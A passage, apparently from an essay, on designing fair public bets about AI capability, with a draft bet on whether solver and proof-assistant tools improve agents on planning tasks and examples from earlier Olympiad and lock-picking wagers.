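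One reader suggested defining "pick" more carefully. A strange custom device should probably count, but a robot arm that takes the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket shouldn't. Another replied that any definition would have loopholes and that finding a good one was a large part of the project's work, so the arbiter should decide. People who translate problems for a solver also have difficulty defining terms precisely.

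About six months later, Goldhaber said his probability had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start and none had, but he didn't concede. At 10 to 1, he breaks even at a probability of 9%, so by then the bet's expected value to him was roughly zero. The deadline for the three locks is the end of December 2026.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, his forecast was right, since he had said this might happen, but the result would be poor evidence about whether such a proof is possible. He had also been willing to discuss a bet that would apply only if someone registered an attempt, which would have separated the question of whether the proof is possible from whether anyone tries. The wager also includes no learning agent for comparison, and a team of engineers could win it for Goldhaber by doing all the work by hand in Lean.

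### A bet on the claim itself

A bet can test only one form of the claim that logic makes agents much more capable. The draft below tests the form in which an agent gets a solver and a proof assistant as tools. The tasks are the warehouse deliveries from earlier sections, and the numbers are only suggestions.

| Clause | Draft | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model that leads a named public ranking on 1 March 2027, in both versions | Any AI could win the Olympiad bet, so a win couldn't show what caused it |
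| Logic | One version can call Z3 and Lean | Christiano's rules treated formal and informal proofs alike |
| Baseline | The other version has the same budget and can run Python, but has no logic libraries and may not build a solver | None of the three bets had a baseline |
| Tasks | 500 new planning problems in ordinary English, which the judge keeps offline | Traders on Manifold argued over whether a new model could win gold on an old Olympiad |
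| Attempts | Each side hands over its finished version before anyone on either side sees the tasks, and only one run counts | A company could try a hundred times and report the best result |
| Threshold | The supporter wins if the version with logic solves at least ten percentage points more tasks | "Pulitzer-caliber" has no agreed measure |
| Probabilities | Both sides publish an exact figure | Yudkowsky first said "at least 16%", and Marcus gave no figure |
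| Date | The judge runs the test in June 2027 | Yudkowsky spoke of the end of 2025, Christiano of the contest in July |
| Judge | A named person, with a named deputy | A market relied on the Grand Challenge, which had gone inactive |
| Void | Only if the model becomes unavailable, or the tools fail a connection test | The lock bet can end without anyone trying to build a lock |

The void clause deliberately omits the case where the tools work but the agent ignores them. The bet then stands, and the sceptic will probably win, because an unused tool adds nothing to the agent.

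Suppose the supporter gives a ten-point gain a probability of 60% and the sceptic gives it 10%. A gain that large would favour the supporter by 60 ÷ 10 = 6 to 1, and a smaller one would favour the sceptic by 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 to 1. Either result would be stronger evidence than in the Olympiad bet because the two forecasts are further apart. A fair bet uses the midpoint of their probabilities, 35%, so the supporter puts up $350 and the sceptic $650. By their own probabilities, each expects to make $250 on average.

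A sharp threshold would count a nine-point gain as a failure, which is a bit unfair. With 500 tasks, the measured gain could also easily be off by three or four points. A second, smaller bet at five points would reduce the influence of luck, and the judge could settle it with the same data.

The sides should also write down what they will conclude from each outcome. In 2022, Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. A sceptic about logic could similarly write down the new estimate they will adopt, if they lose, of how much a solver will help the next generation of models. Otherwise the loser can pay without changing their mind. Michael Vassar, who took the other side of a $500 bet on Olympiad gold, asked his opponent how winning such a bet could get people to change their minds, according to *I bet $500 on AI winning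 the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

Judging the bet would cost more than the stakes. If each of the 500 problems takes 20 minutes to write and check, the work would take about 167 hours and cost about $5,000 at $30 an hour. A company that needs the answer anyway might pay for it, but two people arguing on a forum probably wouldn't.

### When a bet doesn't help

The supporter and the sceptic may find that they both expect a gain of about four points in 2027. The supporter may think logic will matter once agents make plans with thousands of steps, while the sceptic may think agents won't need it by then. The two would then be in the same position as Christiano and Yudkowsky, who each thought the present-day world fitted their own theory. Finding this out is still useful, because they can stop arguing about today's agents.

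Other versions of the claim concern systems that nobody has built. Someone who believes that a frontier model needs explicit symbols in its internal design can't test this for $5,000, because a developer would have to train one model with the symbols and a comparable one without them. A bet that applies only if someone trains both models is fair to both sides, but it may never pay out.

Bets can also reward the person who knows the field better or reads the rules more carefully. Christiano was wary of letting Yudkowsky pick arbitrary things to predict, because the result would then depend more on differences in specialist knowledge than on differences in worldview. The result can also depend heavily on one clause. In a side forecast on the Olympiad, Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the "hardest problem". He defined this as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3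 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which cases problem 3 would count.

In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. Because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. He had a sensible reason for the rule, since he expected algebra to be easier for machines than combinatorics. But anyone who had bet against him on the plain meaning of "hardest problem" would have felt cheated.
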